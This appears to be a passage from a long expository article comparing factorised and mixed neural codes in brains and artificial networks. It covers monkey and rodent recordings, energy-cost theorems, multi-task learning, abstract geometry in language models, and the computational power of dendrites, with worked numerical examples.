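The mixing can be linear or nonlinear. Let c be 1 in one context and −1 in another, and let v be 1 when an animal can expect a reward and −1 when it can't. Two neurons might have these firing rates:

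linear: r = 6 + 2c + 3v

nonlinear: r = 6 + 2c + 3v + cv

Switching context changes the first neuron's firing rate by 4 whether or not a reward is due. It changes the second neuron's rate by 6 when a reward is due and by 2 when it isn't.

The extra term is useful to later neurons. Suppose a neuron should fire when exactly one of c and v is 1, the "exclusive or" again. If all its inputs mix c and v linearly, then for any choice of weights, the weighted sums for the two "yes" cases add up to the same total as those for the two "no" cases. No threshold can then have both "yes" cases above it and both "no" cases below. Adding an input that contains cv makes such a threshold possible. Nonlinear mixing therefore lets a simple readout compute many more functions.

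A code can mix factors linearly and still be factorised in the subspace sense, as the rotated code for coloured shapes does. Nonlinear mixing adds dimensions that depend on the particular combination of factors, as in the joint code.

Neuroscientists disagree about how common nonlinear mixed selectivity is. *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal* reports only a limited amount in two areas of cortex, with more in the prefrontal area. *Sequential neuronal processing of number values, abstract decision, and action* describes some prefrontal neurons that responded only to a number or only to a decision, and others that mixed the two. Determining how a whole population arranges its factors requires a different test from counting types of neuron.

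### Testing a decoder on conditions it has not seen

Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020), in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, trained two monkeys on a task with a hidden rule. A monkey held down a button, saw one of four familiar pictures, then had to either release the button or keep holding it. Correct responses earned a reward for two of the pictures but not for the other two. After 50 to 70 trials, the rules for all four pictures changed without warning, and later they changed back. Immediately after a switch, the monkeys did worse than chance. But once they had experienced the change with one picture, they did better than chance on pictures they had not yet seen under the new rules, so they had evidently learned that the rules change together.

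Four pictures in two contexts make eight conditions, which cover every combination of context, reward and action. The researchers recorded 1,378 neurons in the hippocampus and two parts of the prefrontal cortex (dorsolateral and anterior cingulate).

In an ordinary decoding test, a decoder learns from some trials of every condition and then classifies other trials of the same conditions. A joint code can pass this test. Bernardi and colleagues instead left whole conditions out of the decoder's training. In this invented example, both neurons mix context and reward, and a decoder learns to identify the context from the two rewarded conditions alone:

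| Condition | Used for | Neuron 1 (r₁) | Neuron 2 (r₂) | 4r₁ + 2r₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context 1, rewarded | Training | 3 | 9 | 30 |
| Context 2, rewarded | Training | 7 | 11 | 50 |
| Context 1, unrewarded | Test | 5 | 5 | 30 |
| Context 2, unrewarded | Test | 9 | 7 | 50 |

The widest-margin boundary between the training conditions is 4r₁ + 2r₂ = 40. It also classifies the unrewarded conditions correctly, because the step from context 1 to context 2 is the same, (4, 2), with or without a reward. If each condition had a random pattern instead, the boundary would do no better than chance on the unrewarded conditions. Bernardi and colleagues call a variable abstract when a decoder is clearly more accurate on conditions it wasn't trained on than it would be with random patterns. They also measured how nearly parallel the steps were, and the two measures mostly agreed.

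Eight conditions can be split into two groups of four in 35 ways. Before each picture appeared, ordinary decoders could recover most of these splits for the previous trial, but very few were abstract. Context and reward were abstract in all three areas, and action was abstract in the two prefrontal areas. In the hippocampus, a decoder could read the action but could not generalise to new conditions.

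The format also changed within a trial. After a picture appeared, an ordinary decoder could identify the context from activity in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex with about 90% accuracy, but decoding fell to chance on conditions left out of training. The same population's code for context was therefore no longer abstract a second after it had been.

Even the abstract codes were not perfectly factorised. In a perfectly factorised code for context, reward and action, the eight patterns would form the corners of a box. Bernardi and colleagues simulated 100 such populations for each area, adjusting the sides of the box so that decoders generalised as well as they did for the real neurons. They then averaged ordinary decoding accuracy over all 35 splits, some of which, like "exclusive or", cannot be separated in a box. For the recordings, the average was 0.70 to 0.75 before the picture and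 about 0.88 after it, higher than in any of the simulations. The real patterns resembled a box distorted in a way that kept most other splits readable while still letting a decoder generalise.

Few neurons responded to a single variable, and the abstract codes did not depend especially on those neurons. So these areas come closer to the subspace definition of factorisation than to the disentangled one.

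The abstract format may matter for behaviour. On trials where the monkeys made mistakes, the generalisation score for context fell by 0.107 in the hippocampus and by 0.069 and 0.065 in the prefrontal areas. Ordinary decoding accuracy also fell, by 0.053 to 0.069, but those estimates were much noisier and the changes were not significant. The contrast between the two measures is therefore less clear than the difference in significance implies.

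Also, the test conditions were new only to the decoder. The monkeys had practised all eight many times, so the experiment shows that their neurons had a format suited to generalisation, but not that this format produced any generalisation.

Other recordings also show mixed neurons forming an orderly population. Chericoni, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position*, recorded hippocampal neurons in people steering a character through an on-screen chase. These neurons mixed the positions of the player, the prey and the predator with the direction of gaze. In the number task above, the prefrontal code for "same" or "different" did not depend on which numbers the animal had compared, and a decoder could apply it to new pairs.

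### Subspaces shared between tasks

The second premise of the sceptical argument requires a system to reuse its separate parts. Tafazoli, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2025), in *Building compositional tasks with shared neural subspaces*, looked for reuse by teaching two monkeys three overlapping tasks. The monkeys saw shapes that varied in both form and colour, and answered by looking towards one of four corners of the screen:

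| Task | Judge | Answer by looking |
|---|---|---|
| S1 | Shape | Upper left or lower right |
| C1 | Colour | Upper left or lower right |
| C2 | Colour | Upper right or lower left |

C1 therefore combines the judgement from C2 with the eye movements from S1. Once a monkey was performing well, the task changed without a signal, and the monkey had to work out the new task from its rewards.

In the lateral prefrontal cortex, a decoder trained to tell red from green during C2 could also do so during C1, and vice versa. The two tasks require different eye movements, so the decoder must have been using colour information. Similarly, a decoder for eye movements transferred between S1 and C1. During C1, information appeared in the shared colour subspace about 63 milliseconds before it appeared in the shared movement subspace. The strength of the colour signal on a given trial also predicted the later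 movement signal along the diagonal used in C1, but not along the one used in C2.

The shared subspaces became more or less active as the monkeys worked out which task they were doing. During a C1 block that followed S1, with a block of C2 in between, accuracy in reading colour from the shared subspace rose from 64% to 69%, while accuracy for shape fell from 53% to 49%, where 50% is chance. These changes were small, but colour information rose as the neurons signalled more clearly that the task was C1.

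Movement codes transferred between tasks in all five recorded regions. Colour codes transferred only weakly and after a delay in three regions outside the lateral prefrontal cortex. In the striatum, a structure deep in the brain, they did not transfer significantly, although a decoder could read colour there within each task. Tafazoli and colleagues suggest that the brain benefits from having both shared and task-specific codes, because shared codes let it apply what it learned in one task to another and task-specific codes prevent interference. Single neurons in every region responded to a mix of variables.

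The monkeys had trained on all three tasks for months, so the study does not show that shared subspaces help an animal learn a new task, as Tafazoli and colleagues acknowledge. *Reusable modular architecture enables flexible cognitive operations* hints that sharing is useful. Animals did better at comparing tones when neurons in their medial prefrontal cortex used more similar subspaces at different stages of the task. This is only a correlation, and it did not appear in the parietal cortex.

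### The energy cost of mixing

In one theory, two biological constraints help determine which kind of code a population of neurons uses: firing rates can't be negative, and activity uses energy. Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022) proved in *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints* that, under certain conditions, these constraints favour neurons that each follow one factor.

Suppose two independent factors, x and y, have a mean of zero and range from −a to a. A neuron responds to a weighted sum of them plus a constant:

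z = w₁x + w₂y + b

The constant b has to be large enough to keep z from going below zero. Because the factors are independent, both will sometimes reach their worst values together, so the smallest possible b is a(|w₁| + |w₂|). The theorem measures energy as the average of z², which equals the variance of z plus b². It also fixes the population's total variance, since otherwise the cheapest solution would be silence. This leaves only the constants to reduce:

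b² = a²(w₁² + w₂² + 2|w₁||w₂|)

Fixing the total variance also fixes the sum of the squared weights across the population, so only the last term can change. That term is zero when each neuron follows at most one factor, meaning at least one of its weights is zero. For example, a neuron with weights 0.8 and −0.6 has the same variance as a neuron with weights 1 and 0, but b² is 1.96a² for the first and a² for the second.

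A second theorem covers neurons that receive only mixtures of the factors and must reconstruct those mixtures. If the mixing is linear and keeps the factors at right angles, the most efficient code still separates the factors. This is consistent with the impossibility theorem of Locatello and colleagues. Their simplest example uses normally distributed factors, which have no lowest value, so adding a finite constant cannot keep the activity positive. Their more general scrambling is nonlinear, which the second theorem excludes.

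Whittington and colleagues also trained artificial networks with these constraints. Small linear networks separated six factors into different units, but stopped doing so when the researchers removed any one of the ban on negative activity, the penalty on activity or the penalty on weights. In deep networks with nonlinear data, the early layers stayed mixed and the later ones separated the factors. Adding a ReLU to a β-VAE to prevent negative codes improved its disentanglement score on pictures of coloured objects. Since ReLUs and weight penalties are common in machine learning, some of the brain's pressure towards separate codes also acts on ordinary networks.

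### Why the corners matter

In *Range, Not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2025) found that whether a representation is modular depends on whether the factors' extreme values occur together, not on whether the factors are independent. Independence would be a demanding condition, since factors in the world are often correlated.

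Take two factors, x and y, that each range from −1 to 1, have a mean of zero and are uncorrelated. A separate code gives each factor its own neuron, and a mixed code rotates them by 45 degrees:

separate: x + b₁ and y + b₂

mixed: (x − y)/√2 + b₃ and (x + y)/√2 + b₄

A rotation does not change x² + y², so the two codes differ in energy only because of their constants. The code with the smaller sum of squared constants uses less energy.

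If every combination of x and y occurs, the data fill a square. The separate code needs constants of 1 and 1. For the mixed code, x − y reaches its minimum of −2 when x is −1 and y is 1, so b₃ must be 2/√2, or 1.41. b₄ must also be 1.41, because both factors can be −1 at once.

Now suppose that only combinations with |x| + |y| ≤ 1 occur. These fill a diamond whose corners are the midpoints of the square's sides. Each factor can still reach −1, but only when the other is 0, so the separate code needs the same constants as before. The lowest value of both x + y and x − y is now −1, so the mixed code needs constants of only 0.71.

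| Combinations that occur | Squared constants, separate code | Squared constants, mixed code | Cheaper code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole square | 1 + 1 = 2 | 2 + 2 = 4 | Separate |
| Diamond only | 1 + 1 = 2 | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | Mixed |

The switch happens between these two cases. If the limit on |x| + |y| is k, where k is between 1 and 2, the mixed code's squared constants total k², so mixing becomes the better code when k falls below 1.41. Removing only the tips of all four corners from the data therefore doesn't change the best code.

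Dorrell and colleagues proved a general version for any finite dataset. Centre each factor on its mean, and let m₁ and m₂ be the lowest values of x and y. For two factors, the cheapest linear code is separate if every pair of non-zero weights satisfies

(lowest value of w₁x + w₂y)² + 2w₁w₂⟨xy⟩ > w₁²m₁² + w₂²m₂²

where ⟨xy⟩ is the average product of the factors. (The theorem assumes that each factor reaches at least as far above its mean as below it, which one can arrange by reversing its sign.) If even one pair of weights breaks the inequality, the best code mixes the factors at least partly. Correlation enters through the middle term, but when all the corners occur it can never be large enough to tip the balance. Two factors could agree 95% of the time and still have separate neurons.

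In linear autoencoders, removing a single data point was enough to switch the best code from separate to mixed. The same pattern appeared, less sharply, in nonlinear networks. One network received a grid with a single lit pixel and had to report which region the pixel was in and where in that region it was. When the researchers removed corner combinations of region and position from the training data, the network's units became mixed. Removing the diagonal combinations did not cause mixing, and correlations that preserved the corners caused less mixing.

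This sensitivity to rare cases comes partly from requiring perfect reconstruction. When Dorrell and colleagues allowed some error, the best code ignored combinations that almost never occurred. For a real brain, the relevant range presumably includes only the combinations an animal meets fairly often.

### Space and reward in the entorhinal cortex

Dorrell and colleagues applied the theory to two seemingly conflicting recordings from the entorhinal cortex, a region next to the hippocampus. Boccara and colleagues had found that grid cells' firing patterns warp towards places where an animal finds rewards, so the cells mix position with reward. Butler and colleagues had found that rewards rotate the patterns but leave them purely spatial.

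Position and reward were correlated in both experiments, so a theory based on independence can't explain the difference. But Boccara's team kept the possible reward sites fixed for a whole day, which ruled out many combinations of position and reward. Butler's team alternated between sessions with a particular rewarded place and sessions with randomly scattered rewards, so every combination could occur.

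To check this reading, Dorrell and colleagues trained linear recurrent networks to report their position and their displacement from a reward. They varied the share of rooms in which the reward had a fixed place. The networks kept separate units for position and reward unless every room had a fixed reward, in which case the units were mixed.

Dorrell and colleagues devised this explanation after both experiments had been done, and the experiments also used different animals and procedures. A stronger test would record from the same animals while changing only which combinations are possible.

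The prefrontal recordings are harder to explain. Bernardi and colleagues' task included every combination of context, reward and action, and in that case the simple theory predicts a separate set of neurons for each variable. Yet they rarely found neurons that responded to only one variable. This is likely because the theory covers only storing factors for a linear readout, whereas the monkeys had to combine the context with the picture to choose an action. Dorrell and colleagues accept that such nonlinear demands probably explain much of the mixing in some prefrontal and hippocampal codes.

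Some mixed selectivity may also be an artefact of variables the experimenter doesn't know about. Dorrell and colleagues simulated an animal that tracks three objects whose positions are correlated, with separate units for each object. An experimenter who knew about only two of the objects would find that the third object's units seem to respond to both, and would wrongly classify them as mixed.

### Training on many tasks

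The energy theory explains what single neurons do, while separate work explains why whole populations develop abstract codes, whether or not their individual neurons have mixed selectivity. This work applies to artificial networks as much as to brains.

In an early example, Bernardi and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers to report whether a handwritten digit from 1 to 8 was odd or even, and whether it was above 4. Of the 35 ways to split the eight digits into two groups of four, only the two it was trained on were abstract in the last hidden layer, although an ordinary decoder could read all 35. Backpropagation had produced the same combination found in the monkeys, with a few abstract variables in a code that kept many other splits readable.

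Johnston and Fusi (2023), in *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks*, scrambled five hidden variables into a code with almost 200 dimensions, then trained networks on different numbers of yes-or-no tasks about the original variables. A network trained on one task collapsed its code onto a single line. With at least as many tasks as variables, the networks recovered an abstract code for the variables. Johnston and Fusi note that sensory codes show similar distortions in animals overtrained on one task, so laboratory recordings may underestimate how abstract a brain's codes are in ordinary life.

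Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel (2025), in *Disentangling Representations through Multi-Task Learning*, proved that an ideal system must form a disentangled representation of a hidden point with D coordinates when it performs the following task. The system receives noisy observations of the point, scrambled by a nonlinear function that loses no information. For each of N straight boundaries, it must give the correct probability that the point is on a given side.

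The system's probability that a point is above a boundary determines how far its best estimate is from that boundary. Suppose the noise in each observation has a spread of 0.2 and the system has received four observations. The spread of their average is then 0.2/√4 = 0.1. If the system gives a probability of 0.84 that the point is above the boundary, its best estimate must lie 0.1 above it, because 84% of the area under a bell curve lies below the point one standard deviation above the mean. A second boundary at a different angle gives a second distance, and two distances fix a point on a plane. In general, the system's internal state must contain its best estimate of all D coordinates if N is at least D and the boundaries face in enough different directions.

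The noise is essential because without it every probability would be 0 or 1, and a point just above a boundary would look the same as one far above it.

This argument shows only that the information is present. Its orderly format comes from the output step, which passes weighted sums of the activity through an S-shaped function. That function has almost the same shape as the curve relating distance to probability, so the weighted sums must be nearly proportional to the distances. A linear readout can therefore recover the coordinates. With many more random boundaries than coordinates, the directions for different coordinates also become orthogonal.

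The theorem guarantees a faithful map of the hidden space, but not a particular set of axes. If the boundaries face evenly in all directions, 45-degree mixtures of colour and shape will be represented just as linearly and orthogonally as colour and shape themselves. Something other than the theorem therefore has to determine which axes count as factors.

Vafidis and colleagues trained recurrent networks on two hidden coordinates, then fitted linear readouts to three quarters of the space and tested them on the remaining quarter. The median r² was 0.96, against 0.97 when the readouts were fitted to all four quarters. Small GPT-2-style transformers did even better with few tasks, and the directions encoding the coordinates were close to orthogonal once there were as many tasks as coordinates. In both kinds of network, single units responded to both coordinates, as prefrontal neurons do.

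### Abstract geometry in language models

These networks were small and their tasks artificial. Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, tested 11 Llama and Qwen models, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on a text version of the hidden-rule task. Each model received a running list of made-up words, left or right responses and payoffs, and had to predict the next correct response. Occasionally, the correct responses for all four words reversed without warning.

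After a reversal, a model that learns each word separately has to make a mistake on every word, while a model that infers the reversal makes one mistake and then gets the other words right. Zeng and Wang classified a session as showing inference if accuracy on the second new word after a reversal was significantly above chance. These models met that criterion in 16.2% of sessions, and the share rose with model size. People showed inference more often, but the comparison favours them because Zeng and Wang excluded 17 of their 58 participants for scoring below 80% overall, while the models only had to be above chance just before each switch.

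The researchers then applied Bernardi's measures to the models' activity. They trained a decoder to identify the context from two of the words and tested it on the other two. It scored 0.75 in sessions without inference and 0.85 in sessions with it, and the difference was concentrated in the higher layers. Word identity was almost perfectly decodable in both kinds of session, so the models that inferred did not simply have a clearer code for everything. However, larger models inferred more often and tended to have more abstract codes for context, so model size may explain part of the difference.

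An abstract code was also not enough for inference. Just before each new word appeared, the models' generalisation score for context was already about 0.90 in sessions without inference. In the human hippocampal recordings that Zeng and Wang used for comparison, context was abstract at that stage mainly in sessions with inference. They suggest that the models differ because the whole history of the task remains in their input as text.

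Extra training on examples of the task raised the models' share of sessions with inference from 16.2% to 76.1% and made the context code more abstract, although the training did not reward any particular geometry. In a second experiment, Zeng and Wang trained the models only to make the steps between conditions parallel, not to predict text. The share of sessions with inference rose to 43.2%, and the training worked much better in the middle and higher layers than in the lower ones.

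The second result is the best evidence that the geometry contributes to the behaviour, but it isn't conclusive. The training required the true context label on every trial, so it may have taught the models to track the context as well as to represent it with this geometry. A control that used the same labels to impose a different geometry would separate these effects.

The third premise of the sceptical argument needs qualifying. The prefrontal cortex can hold a variable in an abstract format before a picture appears and lose that format a moment later, and the same grid cells may separate position from reward or mix them, depending on where rewards can occur. Artificial networks also have both factorised and mixed codes, and some of the same conditions affect which they form, including the range of combinations they encounter and the number of tasks they must perform. On this evidence, brains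 and networks differ in how often and how reliably they factorise. A fair comparison has to give both the same task.

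## What biological neurons compute that artificial units do not

Comparing codes doesn't show whether the parts that produce them are alike. The fifth premise of the sceptical argument is that artificial units and their wiring are too unlike neurons to do the brain's work. A single biological neuron can indeed compute things that a single artificial unit can't. The standard example is "exclusive or" (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two inputs is on.

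### Exclusive or in one cell

Suppose a unit calculates w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b and answers yes when the total is above zero. Each input is 1 when it is on and 0 when it is off. To compute XOR, the unit has to meet four conditions:

- neither input on: b ≤ 0
- only the first on: w₁ + b > 0
- only the second on: w₂ + b > 0
- both on: w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0

Adding the two "yes" conditions gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0, while adding the two "no" conditions gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b ≤ 0. These contradict each other, so no choice of weights works.

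A pyramidal cell avoids the contradiction because its dendrites process signals before the cell body adds them up. Many of its excitatory synapses contain NMDA receptors, which pass current only if the sending neuron has released its chemical signal and the voltage on the branch is already raised. At rest, magnesium ions block most of these receptors. A formula that Jahr and Stevens published in 1990 gives the unblocked fraction at voltage V, here for a typical magnesium concentration:

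B = 1 / (1 + e^(−γV) / 3.57)

The constant γ determines how sharply the block lifts. If γ is 0.08 per millivolt, the fraction rises from about 1% at −70 millivolts to 24% at −30. A few active synapses therefore have little effect. When many neighbouring synapses are active at once, they raise the voltage, which unblocks more receptors and raises the voltage further. This feedback produces a local surge called an NMDA spike.

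A branch like this works roughly as an "and" gate, and two of them are enough for XOR. Suppose a cell receives separate signals for "A on", "A off", "B on" and "B off". The signals for "A on" and "B off" go to branch 1, and the other two go to branch 2. One active signal on a branch contributes 0.1 to the cell body, but two on the same branch trigger a spike and contribute 1.

| A | B | Branch 1 | Branch 2 | Total | Total without NMDA spikes |
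|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| On | Off | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Off | On | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 |
| On | On | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

A threshold of 0.5 at the cell body now gives the right answer in all four cases. Without the spikes, the cases look the same because two signals are always active.

*Dendrites and Efficiency* describes another way to compute XOR. Some dendritic calcium spikes are largest when the input barely reaches their threshold and shrink as the input gets stronger, so a branch can respond to one input but not to two.

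In the NMDA example, each branch detects a combination, much as the red-square unit does in the joint code. Dendrites therefore reduce the resources needed to combine factors, which is useful for binding, but they don't separate factors that are already mixed in the input.

### Imitating a neuron with a network

The XOR result shows that a pyramidal cell can do more than one artificial unit, but it doesn't show how much more. In *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020) measured the difference by training networks to predict a neuron's spikes from its inputs, millisecond by millisecond. They scored each network by its AUC, the probability that it gives a higher rating to a random millisecond with a spike than to a random one without. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect prediction gives 1.

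An integrate-and-fire neuron is a simple model that adds up its inputs, lets the total leak away and fires at a threshold. A network with one hidden unit imitated it almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.997. Ordinary fully connected networks failed to imitate a detailed simulation of a pyramidal cell from layer 5 of a rat's cortex. A temporal convolutional network, which slides learned filters along the recent history of the inputs, reached an AUC of 0.991 on this simulation with seven layers of 128 units.

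The published version, *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), gives a range of five to eight layers. It also reports that one hidden layer was enough once the researchers removed the NMDA receptors from the simulation, so these receptors were the main reason the network needed more layers.

However, the number of layers is not a fixed property of the neuron. *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree* points out that the original network's performance had almost levelled off at four layers, and that the seven-layer version had 9.2 million weights. Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023), in *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, matched the same simulated cell using internal memory units that fade at different speeds and a small network that updates them from the current input. Their model needed only about 53,000 parameters, or about 8,000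 when it first summed neighbouring synapses into branches.

The smaller model still needed 10 to 20 memory units and a nonlinear way of combining inputs, so the cell computes much more than a single weighted sum. But much of the original network's size came from an architecture poorly suited to the job. According to *Dendrites and Efficiency*, Poirazi and Mel showed in 2003 that a network with two layers of units could predict a pyramidal cell's average firing rate. The greater depth was for predicting the timing of individual spikes, and some of that precision may make no difference to the cells that receive them.

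### Human and rat neurons

Aizenbud, Yoeli and colleagues, in *What makes human cortical pyramidal neurons functionally complex*, kept the imitating network fixed and varied the neuron. They simulated 12 human and 12 rat pyramidal cells from several layers of cortex and trained a three-layer convolutional network on each. Their complexity index, which they published in the journal PNAS in 2026, is higher when the network does worse:

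index = log₁₀(1000 × (1 − AUC)) / 2

The index is 0 for an AUC of 0.999 and 1 for an AUC of 0.9. The human cells averaged 0.380 and the rat cells 0.224, with no overlap between the two groups. The best predictor of a cell's index was the total surface area of its dendrites (R² = 0.74).

These averages correspond to AUCs of about 0.994 and 0.997, so the formula magnifies small differences. The data on Hugging Face's *FCI neuron TCNs* page show an AUC above 0.99 for every cell, so three layers were enough to imitate all of them well. This is consistent with the 2021 result, because Aizenbud and colleagues left out the dendritic ion channels that produce calcium spikes, as they lacked well-tested models of these channels for most cells.

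The researchers also built part of the species difference into the simulations. They gave the human cells stronger NMDA receptors with a larger γ, based on earlier measurements, although they cite conflicting evidence about human synapses. When they gave every cell rat synapses, the gap shrank but remained significant. Each micrometre of dendrite had one excitatory and one inhibitory synapse, so larger cells had more inputs. Having more inputs may itself make a cell harder to imitate, regardless of how the cell processes them.

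In *The secret to human cognition might lie in the complex computing power*, Dolan (2026) reports a suggestion that complex cells help explain human intelligence. The index can't test this, because a cell can be hard to imitate without doing anything useful. For example, a device that took its answers from a huge random table would be extremely hard to imitate.

### Training one neuron on real tasks

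*What can a neuron compute* (2026) tests usefulness more directly. A deep network first learns to imitate a detailed model of a rat layer 5 cell. Backpropagation through this "digital twin" then shows how to change each synapse's strength and location on the dendrites so that the cell performs a task.

After this training, the model neuron classified images and sounds much more accurately than a perceptron or an integrate-and-fire neuron. It also solved XOR and 10-bit parity, the task of telling whether an odd number of ten inputs are on. Parity is hard because changing any one input reverses the answer, so no single input is informative. Removing the NMDA receptors or collapsing the dendrites made the neuron perform much worse.

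A realistic model neuron can therefore use its complexity to perform difficult tasks, at least when backpropagation has set its synapses. Real neurons have no digital twin to set their synapses this way, so the result does not show whether they could learn the same settings.

All three studies used simulations. In Quanta Magazine's *How Computationally Complex Is a Single Neuron?*, computational neuroscientist Grace Lindsay said that the 2021 work compares one model with another. Researchers can't yet record all of a real neuron's inputs and outputs, and real neurons may be more complex than the simulated ones.

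Recordings from living animals support the idea that dendrites work partly on their own. Scientific American's *Neuroscientists have vastly underestimated brain cells’ computing power* describes a study in which Attila Losonczy's team measured voltages in different parts of single hippocampal neurons while mice explored virtual environments. In familiar places, the dendrites mostly matched the cell body. In a new environment, some dendrites began to represent the new location before the cell body did. When the researchers moved a reward within a familiar place, some dendrites kept traces of their old activity after the cell body had adjusted. These results do not show what function the branches compute.

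### A difference in cost

A network can use several units where the brain uses one neuron. For 10-bit parity, eleven simple threshold units are enough. Let the hidden unit hₖ output 1 when at least k of the ten inputs are on, and 0 otherwise. The last unit calculates:

h₁ − h₂ + h₃ − h₄ + … + h₉ − h₁₀

With three inputs on, this is 1 − 1 + 1 = 1, and with four on, it is 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 = 0. The networks that imitated pyramidal cells are another example, since they also consist of simple units. So does Claude, the AI model with which Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. The gap between a neuron and a unit therefore limits what one unit can do, but mainly affects how many units a network needs.

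Idan Segev, a co-author of the 2021 study, told Quanta Magazine that AI developers should replace each simple unit with one that is itself deep. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist, thought it was an open question whether this would give any computational advantage. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs*, tested a simple version. Each of their units has K branches, and its output is the sum of theirs:

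h = f(w₁·x + b₁) + f(w₂·x + b₂) + … + f(w_K·x + b_K)

Each branch is an ordinary artificial unit, so one dendritic unit is a small hidden layer with a single output. To make the comparison fair, Wu and colleagues kept the number of weights the same. A layer of eight ordinary units with eight inputs each has 64 weights, and so does a layer of four dendritic units with four branches per unit and four inputs per branch.

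On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, networks with dendritic units were about as accurate as ordinary networks if they had at least a quarter as many units. This was also true when the researchers removed 85% of the weights. The dendritic networks gained little learning capacity, but they had fewer outputs to send between layers, which can greatly reduce energy use. On a computer chip, fetching two numbers from memory can use about 64,000 times as much energy as adding them, and long-distance signals in brains also take a lot of energy.

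Chavlis and Poirazi (2024), in *Dendrites endow artificial neural networks with accurate, robust and parameter-efficient learning*, had found a larger advantage. Their networks also restricted which inputs each branch received, and they recognised images better than ordinary networks while using far fewer parameters. Wu and colleagues, who include Poirazi, attribute such gains mainly to sparse connections and less redundancy rather than to the branches' nonlinearity.

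Most units in the dendritic networks learned to respond to several classes of image, while units in ordinary networks tended to specialise in one. This finding concerns classes rather than factors, but it gives no reason to expect dendrites to produce units that each follow a single factor.

*Avoiding Catastrophe* argues that extra units can't always replace dendrites. In its experiments, networks learned several tasks by trial and error, and learning one task could interfere with another. A three-layer network with active dendrites did far better than an ordinary one with 500,000 more non-zero parameters. The dendritic network also kept most of its units inactive at any one time, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dendrites. The experiments also tested only what the networks learned, and a larger ordinary network might be able to represent a good solution that training doesn't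 find. Biological detail could still matter by making some solutions easier to learn.

### Many simple units or fewer complex ones

If the difference is one of efficiency, the practical problem is how to divide a limited number of parameters between having more neurons and making each one more complex. Spieler, Martius and Levina (2026), in *Scaling Laws and Tradeoffs in Recurrent Networks of Expressive Neurons*, built networks from a version of the leaky-memory neuron and varied both. When the total number of parameters was fixed, the best networks had intermediate values of each. For predicting text from Wikipedia, the best network at one parameter count had 512 neurons with 15 memory units each, and the best at four times that count had 1,024 neurons with 25 each.

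Their explanation treats each neuron as a noisy channel. A more complex neuron is less noisy, but the budget then buys fewer of them. Leaving aside a limit on how precise a neuron can become, the useful information in a layer is

I = ½ Σ log₂(1 + s / i^β), summed over i = 1 to N

where N is the number of neurons, s is each neuron's signal-to-noise ratio, and a larger β means that the neurons repeat one another more.

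As an invented example, suppose a network has 24 parameters, each neuron uses one for connections and k for internal complexity, s equals k², and β is 1. Twelve neurons with k = 1 carry 1.9 bits, four with k = 5 carry 7.3, and one with k = 23 carries 4.5. The neurons with k = 1 are too noisy, and the complexity of the single neuron with k = 23 doesn't compensate for having no others.

These results suggest that simple units are not always the best way to use a fixed number of parameters. However, the results come from one family of neuron models, and the number of parameters is only a rough proxy for the energy and space that limit a brain.

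### Excitation and inhibition

An artificial unit can have positive weights to some units and negative weights to others, whereas a cortical neuron normally either excites its targets or inhibits them. Some cortical inhibition works by shunting, which lets excitatory current leak out of a dendrite and so divides the signal instead of subtracting from it. For example, with an excitation of 6 and an inhibition of 2, subtraction gives 4, while a simple form of division gives 6 / (1 + 2) = 2. If the excitation doubles, the divided signal doubles to 4, but the subtracted one rises from 4 to 10.

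Adding this biological detail doesn't reliably help. In *Trainable sparse dendritic networks reveal regime-dependent roles for shunting inhibition and morphology* (2026), dendritic trees classified images more accurately with shunting inhibition than with additive inhibition only when excitation dominated the inputs. In networks of point neurons, shunting was usually less accurate. It was 3.4 percentage points more accurate when excitation and inhibition were equal, but additive inhibition did unusually badly in that case. The researchers reused the trees' training settings for the point neurons, which might have done better with settings tuned for them.

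*Synaptic clustering emerges from learning and supports covariance discrimination* (2026) trained model neurons with separate excitatory and inhibitory weights and NMDA-like branches to distinguish inputs by how they varied together. Neurons with a single level of branches did about as well as ordinary networks with the same number of parameters. Neurons with a full branching tree did better, until accuracy levelled off in large networks. These constraints also caused synapses to form clusters on the branches during training. The clusters served to detect relationships between inputs, which is different from giving each factor its own code.

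### Feedback and spikes

Cortical neurons also send signals to one another within an area and back to earlier areas. Spieler and colleagues (2026) trained networks on Wikipedia text and found that having too few connections from the input or too few between neurons hurt performance. Once there were enough input connections, almost all further improvement came from adding connections between neurons. Larger networks worked best with a higher share of these recurrent connections.

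More feedback doesn't necessarily mean more factorisation. In the experiments with five hidden factors, the recurrent networks that Shai and colleagues trained separated the factors less sharply than transformers did. Those networks had much simpler feedback than the cortex, but the result is a reason not to assume that feedback is what artificial networks lack.

Spieler and colleagues also replaced graded outputs with all-or-none ones, as in spiking neurons. The task was to add two spoken digits. On a fixed budget, intermediate complexity was still best, but accuracy fell more steeply on either side of it than with graded outputs. The test measured only accuracy, so it remains unknown whether spikes change the internal code.

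### Sparse wiring

Each cortical neuron connects to only a small fraction of the others. Adorante, Spieler and Levina (2026), in *The Computational Value of Sensory-Aligned Receptive Fields Depends on Neuronal Expressivity*, tested whether this sparseness is useful in itself or only when it suits the task. In networks that recognised spoken digits, each neuron received the same number of connections, but its sound inputs came from either neighbouring or randomly chosen frequencies.

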